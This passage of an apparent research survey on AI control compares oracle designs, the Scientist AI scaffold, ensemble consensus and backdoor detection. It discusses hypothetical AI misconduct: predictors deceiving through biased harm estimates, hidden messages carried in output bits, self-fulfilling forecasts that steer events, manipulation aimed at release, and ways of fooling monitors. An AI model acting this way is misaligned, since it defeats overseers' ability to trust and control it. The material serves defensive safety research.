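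They also concede that a network might have beliefs it cannot express in words, which would never appear in the Explainer's statements. Readable reasoning therefore makes some forms of hidden agency harder, especially those that need a long chain of new steps for each query, but it protects much less against a bias that acts within each pass.

### Budgets and stopping rules

The Scaffold can count every call to the Explainer and the Predictor, so ordinary code can enforce a budget. Capping the length of each explanation limits how many steps can depend on one another, while capping the number of explanations mainly limits the total computation. Fifty independent explanations take fifty times the computation of one, but the longest chain of dependent steps does not grow.

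The average is unreliable when it uses too few draws. For the conjecture with two lemmas, a single draw is typically off by about 0.26. Averaging a hundred draws reduces this error to about 0.026, and each further halving of the error takes four times as many draws. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) warns that a few samples can give a poor estimate when many different possibilities contribute to the average. It describes training a network to output the average directly by penalizing the squared difference between its output and one sampled value at a time. The network can then answer in one pass again, but this also brings back the amortization gap.

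Rare disasters are especially easy to miss. If one explanation in a thousand reveals a danger, a hundred samples will include no such explanation about 90% of the time, and the Guardrail will then underestimate the harm. A budget meant to restrict hidden search can therefore make even an honest Guardrail less safe.

Instead of using a fixed budget, a system can stop when further computation no longer helps. When Cremer and colleagues optimized the bell curves for each image, they checked for improvement every 100 steps and stopped after ten consecutive checks showed none. This saves computation on easy cases but sets no maximum for hard ones. A Scaffold could combine this rule with an upper limit.

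Sampling should not stop as soon as the result is acceptable. Suppose the true probability of harm is 1.5%, the limit is 1%, and the Guardrail samples outcomes one at a time. If the Scaffold releases the answer once the running average falls below the limit, there is a 98.5% chance that it will release the answer after the first draw, because one harmless outcome gives an average of zero. If the number of draws is instead fixed in advance at 10,000, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, and the Guardrail would almost certainly block the answer. Any rule that stops early would also favor an Explainer that proposed reassuring statements first, whether or not the Explainer had learned to do so for that purpose.

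A limit on the number of steps is also easy to raise. Marino and colleagues trained their network with 16 refinement steps, but its estimates stayed stable when they ran it for hundreds. The limit is a setting in the surrounding code, so an operator who wants better answers can change it without retraining the network. Auditors would have to check the setting in use as well as the one in the design.

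If the explanations still disagree when the budget runs out, the Scaffold can withhold the answer, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses when uncertainty is large. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates can all share a bias. For example, a Predictor with the server-contract rule would halve its estimate of harm whichever explanation the Explainer proposed. More samples would reduce random error but not this bias.

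## The low-bandwidth oracle and answers limited to probabilities

A network can affect the world only through its answers, however much computation it uses, so designers can also restrict what those answers contain. An AI that can only answer questions is called an oracle. If it answers in prose, it could still persuade its users to give it more freedom. In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs to prevent this. Both pessimistically assume that the oracle is a capable optimizer and will manipulate people whenever that increases its reward. *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, compares the task to a problem in cryptography, where a user wants answers from the oracle without key information reaching an eavesdropper.

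### An answer that nobody reads

The first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a city asks how many homes will flood this spring. A random device seals the answer with probability ε. If it does, a program waits until the end of spring, compares the sealed answer with the number of flooded homes, and gives a reward for accuracy. If it doesn't, the city reads the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Therefore

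expected reward = ε × (expected score when nobody reads the answer)

The oracle cannot change ε, so it can increase its expected reward only by being accurate in the sealed case. An answer written to frighten the city's engineers earns no extra reward in that case, because they never see it. With ε at 1/100, the city reads 99 of every 100 answers, but 10,000 questions provide only 100 scores to train on.

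The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If it predicts that 400 homes would flood, the engineers may read the forecast, open the gates early and save most of them. The forecast then looks wrong even though it was useful. The city can't ask this oracle for a plan, because nobody can measure how well a plan works if nobody reads it.

The design fails if the oracle can influence the sealing device, or if the city asks again after an answer has been sealed. In the second case, the oracle's reward depends on a world in which people read a later answer. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the oracle should assume all its future answers will be sealed too. Armstrong replied that n sealed answers in a row have probability εⁿ, and that the oracle would then be predicting a world full of frustrated users. If ε is 1/100, the probability of five sealed answers in a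 row is one in ten billion.

Another reader asked what would stop an oracle from giving the same manipulative answer to every question until someone read it. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. It covers a single question, and the episode ends before anyone reads an unsealed answer, so nothing that happens later affects the reward the oracle is maximizing. A third reader objected that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of how similar oracles had answered in the past. If a manipulative answer made it seem more likely that one of them was already free and would soon free the others, the oracle could have a reason to give that answer even within one episode.

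Armstrong also argued that people give the oracle its reward function and can therefore make it episodic. This argument is weaker for a trained network, which may learn a different objective, as the maze-solver that went for red objects did. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly assume that a predictor chooses each output for its own accuracy, not to make later predictions easier. They treat the chance of training such a predictor as a separate question.

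### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of permitted answers, and its reward depends on what happens after people act on its choice. For example, the managers of a reservoir could list eight schedules for releasing water. The oracle picks one, the managers follow it, and at the end of the season the oracle receives a larger reward if floods did less damage. Because people act on the answer, this oracle can recommend plans.

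A choice among eight schedules carries three bits of information, which is far too little for a persuasive message. The managers have also approved every schedule on the list, so the most harm the oracle can do is to pick the worst of them. This protection holds whatever the oracle's goals are, because even a network with hidden agency has only eight possible answers. The counterfactual design, by contrast, gives no protection against a network whose goals don't include the reward.

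The answers on the list must be as safe as the managers think they are. Suppose the sixth schedule prevents every flood by nearly emptying the reservoir before a dry summer. If the reward counts only flood damage, the oracle will choose that schedule. Asking a long series of questions is also risky because the answers can together form a message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend tasks that divide into small questions, with people verifying each answer before they ask the next question. They also warn about using several oracles. When one oracle's answer has to wait for another's, each can supply part of a dangerous message, and both benefit if the whole message persuades someone to release them.

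### Counting bits

The Predictor in the Scientist AI design also chooses each answer from a fixed list. Bengio and colleagues (2026) specify that a released answer is either a probability with B binary digits, strictly between 0 and 1, or a refusal to give one. With eight digits, there are 255 possible probabilities and one refusal, so each of the 256 possible answers carries at most eight bits. Ten thousand answers can carry 80,000 bits, the size of a plain-text document of about 1,700 words.

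A network that has to appear accurate can't use all of this capacity. Suppose auditors notice an error only if it exceeds two percentage points. Neighbouring eight-bit probabilities are about 0.4 points apart, so the network can choose among 11 values undetected. This gives it about 3.5 bits per answer, or 35,000 bits in 10,000 answers. If the Scaffold rounds each answer to the nearest 10%, the network can choose between two answers only when the honest probability is within two points of a rounding boundary. For evenly spread probabilities this happens 40% of the time, and the total falls to about 4,000 bits.

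Rounding also removes information that users need. The smallest probability an eight-bit answer can express is 1/256, or about 0.4%. Someone who wants to know whether the risk of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million needs about 20 bits. The Guardrail's answers need the most bits when the possible harm is greatest, because it has to make such distinctions then.

A limit on the size of each answer does little without a limit on the total. The Scaffold could allow a project 1,000 bits, which is enough for 125 eight-bit answers. The total must cover all users who might combine their answers, because 100 users with 1,000 bits each would receive 100,000 bits between them. It must also include any of the Explainer's statements returned with the probability. At up to 17 bits per token, a 500-token explanation can carry 8,500 bits, over a thousand times as many as the number it explains.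 Returning readable reasoning helps auditors but removes most of the protection of a narrow output.

A strict limit on the total number of bits restricts how detailed a message can be, so it can prevent an oracle from explaining how to build a weapon or arguing for its own release. But it can't make a yes-or-no answer safe when one of the two choices is disastrous. Suppose officials will evacuate the town below a dam if the probability of failure is above 10%. The honest probability is 30%, but the Predictor outputs 5%. The officials' decision depends on only one bit of this answer, whether the probability is above 10%, and that bit leaves the whole town in danger.

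### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Suppose a regulator publishes the Predictor's estimate that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is 5%, few depositors withdraw their money and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 95%, depositors rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 95%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the one the Predictor gives determines whether the bank is likely to survive. An auditor who compares its forecasts with events will find nothing wrong. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose freely among such self-fulfilling answers.

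Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. With the −log penalty used to train the lawn network, the two forecasts have the same average penalty, about 0.199. If a panic made failure 99% likely instead of 95%, a published forecast of 99% would have an average penalty of only 0.056, because the outcome would be easier to predict. A network selected for its accuracy after publication would therefore score better by starting the bank run, even if it had no preference about banks.

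*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes this as a general problem with scoring rules that normally reward honesty, because they give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. A network could exploit this without engineers training it to do so. For example, Hudson describes a learned internal search that chooses forecasts by their expected score. Such a search could steer events while fully optimizing its training objective. Restricting it to one question at a time wouldn't help, because a single forecast is enough to start the run.

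Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% leads to extra care and so turns out too high, while any forecast of 70% or less turns out too low. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't get the extra care.

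### One correct answer to each query

Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that every consistent query should have a unique correct probability. The bank question seems to have two because it leaves open which forecast the depositors will see. If the query includes the condition that nobody sees the forecast, the answer is the bank's chance of failing without that influence, perhaps 5%. This condition serves the same purpose as sealing the counterfactual oracle's answer. For the hospital patient, the answer is 90%, assuming that doctors give no extra care without a forecast. A doctor who reads this answer will provide the extra care.

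This works only if the premise is possible according to the training data. If the premise has probability zero, the answer is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by that probability. Very unlikely premises also cause problems. If a premise has a probability of one in a billion and the network's estimates are off by one in a million, the errors are a thousand times larger than the number it divides by. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Guardrail reject queries whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially if the answer could do harm.

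A regulator that always publishes its forecasts could run into this limit, because the data would contain no unpublished ones. Sealing a random 1% of forecasts would keep the premise realistic and let the regulator check the answers against what happened. The Guardrail can still withhold a forecast that would do harm if published.

### Choosing a forecast by an audited rule

Under the 2026 plan, the Predictor estimates the chance that the bank fails if the regulator publishes a forecast of 5%, if it publishes 6%, and so on. Each of these queries has one correct answer. A forecast q is self-consistent if the Predictor's estimate, given that the regulator publishes q, is also q. With eight-bit answers, the Scaffold can try all 255 probabilities and list the self-consistent ones.

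If several forecasts qualify, an explicit rule that people have audited chooses among them, and it may prefer the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, the Scaffold would choose 5%. The choice still affects the world, but the rule behind it is now in code that anyone can read. A harm rule gives less guidance for an election that either candidate will win if the forecast names them as the favorite. Any rule that selects a forecast there also selects the winner, so the Scaffold would do better to withhold the forecast.

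When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing one that comes as close as possible. In the hospital example, this would mistakenly select a forecast of 70%, which would leave the patients without extra care. That forecast is 20 points off the resulting death rate, while any forecast high enough to bring extra care is off by more than 50. To avoid this, the audited rule would have to give the predicted deaths priority over consistency, or the doctors would have to ask a different question.

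The rule also depends on honest estimates for forecasts that the regulator never publishes. If the Predictor falsely reports that publishing 5% would lead to a 95% chance of failure, the Scaffold will discard the safe forecast and may find only the dangerous one. Nobody would then observe what publishing 5% would have done. To train the Predictor on such effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a prediction influences its own outcome and adding the results to the training data.

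### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution starts with the doctors asking instead for two estimates, the patient's chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. Each estimate assumes a particular decision, so it can't change the outcome by changing that decision. But a single predictor can still influence which option the doctors choose. Its score depends only on its estimate for that option, since nobody observes what would have happened under the other. If it honestly reports 20% with care and 90% without, the doctors provide the care and its average penalty is 0.500. It can reduce this penalty by lying. If it claims that care raises the risk to 95%, the doctors don't provide it, and the predictor's honest estimate of 90% without care has an average penalty of only 0.325. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes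 alike can prevent this with one predictor if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

With two predictors, each can be scored by the other's penalty minus its own. Neither then gains an advantage by choosing an easier case to predict, because that lowers both penalties. Suppose the doctors judge each option by the more favourable of the two estimates. If one predictor falsely reports 95% and the other honestly reports 20%, the doctors provide care. The first predictor's average penalty is 2.41 and the second's is 0.50, so the first scores −1.91 on average. If both report 95%, the doctors withhold care and each predictor scores zero, but either could gain 1.91 by reporting 20% instead.

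Hudson proves that when all predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own answers. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve that, so Hudson expects such an incentive for honesty to appear only if someone deliberately builds it in. These rules only weakly reward honesty about the options not taken. A decision maker can strengthen that reward by sometimes choosing at random among the options they would accept.

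Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker tended to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred, and the training deliberately let the predictors improve their scores by influencing that choice. Under ordinary scoring, accuracy on the chosen actions rose the most, but accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising under zero-sum scoring.

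In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other removed the manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the incentive. The tests used no real data, and Hudson says more theory is needed for predictors with different information.

The method is also hard to combine with the Scientist AI plan. If engineers train the predictors on real decisions, each score depends on what happened after someone acted on a forecast, and the plan's consequence-invariant training excludes such feedback. Competition also restrains only predictors that optimize for their scores. Two networks that shared a different goal could pursue it even if their scores fell.

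### Designs, proofs and programs

An engineer can learn from a probability how likely a bridge is to hold, but a probability can't contain a bridge design, a proof or a computer program. People who want one of these from a system limited to probabilities have to propose it themselves or build it from many small answers.

Choosing among candidates that people propose takes little bandwidth. A chemist can list 1,000 compounds, have the Predictor score each one, and let the Scaffold release only the name of the best, which takes ten bits. But this works only if the list includes a good compound. If one compound in a billion works and the chemist lists 1,000 at random, the chance that the list contains one that works is about one in a million. Successive questions can search a larger space. Thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to find one item among a billion, if each question divides the remaining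 candidates in half.

The Predictor can even write text this way. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that asking for the probability that a text continues with a particular token can recover the predictions of an ordinary language model. They argue from this that their format need not lose any of a language model's predictive power, though they haven't tested it. But if the Predictor can produce text, the format alone doesn't keep the bandwidth low. With 100,000 possible tokens, finding each token by repeatedly halving the list takes about 17 questions. A program of 1,000 tokens would need about 17,000 answers, or 136,000 bits at eight bits each. A limit of 1,000 bits would allow only the first seven tokens.

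Proofs are the easiest of these to make safe, because ordinary code can check every step of a formal proof before the Scaffold requests the next. This follows Armstrong and O'Rorke's advice about small questions with answers that people can verify. The Scaffold can also give variables standard names, which leaves less room for a message. Most programs and physical designs have no such checker. Each part may pass its own test while the whole contains a flaw that appears only when the parts work together, and any length limit that allows the whole design also leaves room for a long message.

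## Consensus among independently trained models

A Predictor that can output only a single number can still give one that is too low, and tests of that network alone may not detect the rule that causes this. If a hidden objective is an accident of one training run, separately trained networks should lack it and should disagree with the first network on queries where it changes the answer. People could then find those queries by comparing the networks' answers, without knowing what the objective is.

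Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that if training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers, any link between what training favours and what is dangerous is a coincidence. Separate training runs have no particular reason to repeat a coincidence, but they will tend to repeat a mistake that the training data encourage. For example, several networks might all learn to predict what a knowledgeable person would assert, and would then agree even where knowledgeable people are wrong.

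### One warning among five estimates

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that releasing an answer will do harm, and they output 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.31 and 0.02. The Guardrail withholds any answer with an estimate above 0.1, so it releases this one if it uses the mean, 0.08, but withholds it if it uses the maximum, 0.31.

These numbers don't show which networks are wrong. The fourth network's estimate may be too high, or it may be the only accurate one while the other four share a rule that hides the harm. Using the maximum protects people in the second case, because one accurate network is enough to block the answer. Using the mean would require two, since replacing one of the 0.02 estimates with a second 0.31 would raise the mean to about 0.14.

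The mean is easier to justify as an accurate estimate. If the networks represented five equally probable theories, the mean of 0.08 would be the correct probability, just as the Scientist AI's average over theories is meant to be. But this assumes that no network chose its estimate for the effect that estimate would have.

Taking the maximum blocks more harmless answers. If each of five networks wrongly flags 2% of harmless queries, independently of the others, at least one of them will flag 9.6% of those queries (1 − 0.98⁵). With a hundred networks, the figure is 87%. Requiring two flags lowers it to 0.4% for five networks, but then the honest network can't block an answer by itself if the other four share a rule that lets it through.

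Taking the maximum also protects only against underestimates. A network that benefited from keeping flood warnings from the public could flag every warning as harmful, and the other four could not overrule it.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that uses disagreement among models to decide when to ask a person. The system learns to imitate a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts, so it must avoid disasters rather than learn from them. It starts with many possible models of the demonstrator, each assigning a probability to every action, and updates the models' posterior probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts.

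At each step the imitator ranks the models by posterior probability. If wₙ is the posterior probability of the nth model, the imitator keeps that model on its shortlist when

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a small number that the designers choose. With α at 0.05 and posteriors of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, the shortlist contains the first three models. The fourth has only about 4% of the combined weight of the first four.

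For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, three models might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 that a reservoir manager would open a gate, and therefore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 that the manager would leave it shut. The imitator then opens the gate with probability 0.3, leaves it shut with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.6.

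The rule, applied to the five estimates of harm, gives 0.02 for harm and 0.69 for no harm. The remaining 0.29, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, is the probability that a person has to decide.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a travel agency, where the demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients. For each booking she specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients quit if it becomes clear that someone is choosing the features with the wrong frequencies. The imitator considered about half a million models, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the bookings, and no client quit. However, the half million models included the correct one, so the simulation satisfied the theory's main assumption.

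### The bound on bad events

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is on the shortlist, the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. A treacherous model can therefore make the imitator ask the demonstrator more often, but it can't make the imitator choose any action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

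Asking still adds to the calculated risk. If θ is the probability of asking, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over many steps, so a useful guarantee also requires the imitator to ask less and less often.

Let w now be the prior probability of the true model, A the number of possible actions, and s = A(24/w + 12)/α³. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all time is at most s, and that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

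Their theorem on bad events combines these results. If the demonstrator would cause some event within t steps with probability p, the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays on the shortlist is at most

t²s / [L − 3 log log(1 + e^(L/3))]³, where L = log(t²s / 27p)

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Even in an easy case, with two actions, a prior of 1/2 on the true model and α at 1/10, the bound over 100 steps falls below 1 only when p is below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. The true model may still leave the shortlist, with probability up to 1/5. Reducing α makes that less likely but makes s much larger.

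The theorem therefore shows that very unlikely disasters stay unlikely in principle, but it does not give a usable safety margin. Real performance may be far better than the bounds. If the half million models in the travel agency had equal priors, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, yet the imitator made only 487 queries.

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the candidates must include a true model and that α is hard to choose without knowing w. They hope a close approximation of the demonstrator would be enough, but leave this to later research.

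### Where critics expect the rule to fail

Cohen presented the rule to other safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the discussion, Paul Christiano asked how many bad models it would have to handle. If N models fit the past equally well and each makes its harmful error at a different time, the imitator may have to make N queries. Cohen agreed this was possible but thought it unrealistic.

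Christiano replied that N could be enormous. If the description of a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than that of the sound model, adding arbitrary bits to it produces about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models, all simpler than the sound one. Cohen expected the treacherous model to have the longer description, because it has to work out the correct answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano countered that part of a program can be longer than the shortest description of the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Bengio's group and Hubinger's disagree over the same unresolved question about simplicity.

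Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a variant that should ask fewer questions. Suppose there are two possible answers and the malign models together have a prior weight of at most ε. The system discards models that past observations have ruled out, then gives an answer only if the remaining models that support it outweigh the others by more than ε. With ε at 0.1, weights of 0.50 and 0.30 produce an answer, because the malign models weigh too little to have created the lead of 0.20. Weights of 0.45 and 0.38 lead to a question. Christiano accepted this argument for a deterministic demonstrator, but he thought the malign models might outweigh the sound one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

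*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post from later in 2021, questions whether a sound model would stay on the shortlist. No realistic model is best at everything, so a malign model may sometimes predict better by luck. Suppose a sound and a malign model start with equal weight, and the next ten questions are all about droughts. If the sound model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the malign model gives it 0.8, the sound model's share of the weight falls below 1%. With α at 0.01, it drops off the shortlist. Cohen replied that there should also be a sound model that predicts droughts well, so the comparison still depends on the total weight of sound and malign models. That is plausible if the system considers every reasonable model, but a handful of trained networks may not include such a model.

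The post also objects that a malign model can control when the system asks for help. A self-driving car, for example, might hand control to a person during a difficult manoeuvre. The theorem rules out some of these problems by assuming that the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Cohen argued that a model has to make a wrong prediction to trigger a request for help, and then loses its influence. One such request in a million steps carries about 20 bits of information, which he considered too little to cause a catastrophe.

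An ensemble of networks with frozen weights lacks this protection. A network that raises a false alarm keeps its vote until the next version, unless the Scaffold records vetoes and removes networks that misuse them.

Cohen regards the rule partly as a precaution. He wrote in the 2021 discussion that using only the most probable model would probably be safe in theory, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes several arguments that advanced imitation of humans could cause extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment.

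### Text and images that several models could have produced

Checking a long output, such as a program or an image, may not reveal a hidden message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this by comparing how likely different models are to produce the same output.

Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that people are willing to assume are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Nobody has to know which s models are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and calculates the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output. It accepts the output with probability

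(mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

With three models and s set to 2, the algorithm accepts a program about 94% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.008, 0.009 and 0.010. If two models give it a probability of one in a million and the third gives it 0.03, the algorithm accepts it about once in 10,000 times. The rejected program may be brilliant, but Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the third model could also be malicious.

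For any set of unsafe outputs, consensus sampling releases one with probability at most R times the average for the safest s models. Suppose two of three models produce a program with a planted flaw once in a million times, and the third always does. Choosing a model at random would release a flawed program about a third of the time. With R at 4, consensus sampling would release one at most four times in a million. The guarantee holds even if nobody can define or recognise a flaw, but it isn't useful if the models that people counted as safe often produce the same flaw.

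Consensus also limits hidden messages, since the unsafe models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information to an output of any length. When R is 3, the limit is two bits per prompt, so a whole program can carry less of an unsafe model's message than a single eight-bit probability can. The bits add up over repeated prompts, so a thousand programs could carry 2,000 bits.

When s is 1, the algorithm weights outputs by the lowest probability any model gives them, the same quantity that Cohen and colleagues use for actions. A single hostile model can then force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving a probability of zero to every output the others would produce. A larger s prevents this if most models are safe and their outputs overlap enough.

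Overlap is the amount of probability that models place on the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is about 35% for ten rounds and 1.5% for forty, but forty rounds also allow ten times as much risk as four rounds.

Even similar models may have almost no overlap on long texts. Suppose two models choose between the same two words at each of 1,000 places, and one picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks the second 60% of the time. Their overlap over the whole text is less than two in a billion, so the algorithm would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and cite earlier experiments in which harmless language models had very little overlap. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, so the algorithm suits a Predictor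 better than a system that writes programs.

### Has disagreement exposed planted behaviour?

Kalai and colleagues also tested their algorithm on images with planted messages. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B to generate pictures for 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, while the third encoded a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. The encoded pictures looked normal, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them.

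Consensus sampling released no pictures with a hidden number in a test of 30 prompts, though with a sample that small the true rate of unsafe releases could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

The experiment tested a favourable case. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third was easy to identify because it gave a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a sanity check.

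Other researchers compare models to find backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference and translates the differences into a ranked list of words. If the suspect was trained to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The planted behaviours in the study include a fixed reply, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. This comparison can suggest what a behaviour is about, while a veto only shows that two answers differ.

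*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses many more models. An authority examines a provider's model using its own pool, which in one experiment contained 90 clean and 90 poisoned models trained in various ways. The pool gives the authority examples of the problem it is looking for, but the owners of a Predictor would not have a collection of networks they knew had hidden objectives.

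All three works study behaviour that was planted in some models and known to be absent from others. They therefore test whether comparing models can expose a difference, but not whether separate training runs that accidentally produce hidden objectives would produce different ones.

In the maze example, two runs might differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If one learns to reach doors and the other learns to reach red things, a blue door will expose the difference. But if each run has a 90% chance of learning to reach red things, five independent runs will all agree on this wrong objective 59% of the time.

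In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger argued that networks from the same basic training process tend to behave very similarly. Kosoy suggested varying the starting weights, adding noise to training, or evolving a population of networks. Cohen thought that a generally intelligent system would have to consider diverse hypotheses anyway, so the remaining problem is extracting them from a network, which he didn't claim would be easy.

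Some practical evidence supports using disagreement as a warning. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, among other conditions, and was more robust as a result. However, Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models from different developers, so those models can fail together.

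### Telling a hidden objective from ordinary uncertainty

Networks can be uncertain without disagreeing. If five networks all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the lowest probabilities they give heads and tails add up to 1, so the rule of Cohen and colleagues doesn't require asking a person. Asking would not help, because nobody can predict the toss.

Networks can disagree simply because data are scarce. Their estimates for an unfamiliar chemical reaction might range from 0.1 to 0.5 because each extrapolates differently. If scarce data is the only cause, more measurements should bring the estimates together, and no network should be consistently too low on every topic where a low answer benefits someone.

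A hidden rule should leave a more regular pattern. For example, the Predictor with the server-contract rule outputs 0.75% where four other networks output about 1.5%. If its estimates also vary randomly by about half a percentage point, an auditor can learn little from a single query. Averaging over 100 such queries reduces the random variation to about 0.05 points, if it is independent across queries, and the gap becomes obvious. Auditors should therefore compare networks across whole topics and record the direction of each difference as well as its size.

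A consistent gap between one network and the others may still be a harmless bias. Auditors can check by changing the consequences of an answer and comparing the networks' responses. Suppose they ask for the probability of rain, first for a gardener and then for a reservoir manager, and four networks move from 60% to 62% while the fifth moves from 65% to 45%. The first four show roughly how much the new wording should matter, so the fifth network's shift needs a different explanation.

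This comparison fails if most of the networks share the objective. A network could also restrict its false answers to questions where honest networks already disagree. When honest estimates of harm range from 0.1 to 0.5, a dishonest estimate of 0.1 doesn't stand out. Using the highest estimate would still block the answer if the threshold were 0.3, but it would also block many harmless answers on the same topic.

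### The cost of training and running several networks

Five networks of equal size cost about five times as much to train as one, and five times as much to run if all of them answer every query. A developer could instead spend the same money on one larger network, which might be more accurate.

The number of networks needed depends on how often training produces a safe one. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* estimates that the ensemble needs roughly ten networks if one run in ten is safe, and about 10,000 if one in 10,000 is. But at the one-in-ten rate, ten independent runs would include a safe one only 65% of the time, and a 99% chance would require 44 runs.

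If the runs aren't independent, these figures can be far too low. The post suggests that most of the uncertainty is about whether the training method works at all, which is the same for every run. If a method has a 50% chance of always producing safe networks and otherwise never produces them, a thousand runs are no more likely than one to include a safe network.

Cohen replied that an ideal Bayesian system already has to compare many models to find the best, so keeping the next-best ones adds little work. Neural network training, however, usually improves a single network. Saving earlier versions of that network would also add little work, but they would resemble one another, and the oldest would disagree mostly because they were worse.

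Consensus sampling also adds work for each answer. Each round generates one output and calculates its probability under every model, so three models with a limit of four rounds require up to four outputs and twelve calculations. The average is lower because the algorithm stops once it accepts an output. If it accepts half of all outputs, it needs about 1.9 rounds on average under the same limit.

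A developer can reduce the running cost by using the ensemble only for the Guardrail. If one call in ten is a safety check and all calls cost the same, using five networks for those checks raises the total running cost by 40%. The developer still has to train all five. Fine-tuning five copies of one base network would be much cheaper. But if the base network contained the rule about server contracts, all five copies could keep that rule and produce the same false estimate.

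## Correlated errors in program versions and language models

Suppose each of five networks makes a dangerous error on 1% of queries. If the errors are independent, all five err together on one query in 10 billion (0.01⁵). Now suppose a tenth of each network's errors have a cause common to all five, such as a false claim that every textbook repeats. All five then err together on about one query in 1,000, which is ten million times the independent rate.

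Adding networks hardly helps, because fifty networks with the same common cause would still err together on one query in 1,000. Halving the share of errors from that cause would halve the joint rate. How well the consensus rules work therefore depends heavily on how many errors the networks share. Researchers have measured shared errors, first in human-written programs and later in language models.

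### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 already used a related method, in which two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

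Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple missile-defence task. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out mistakes that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

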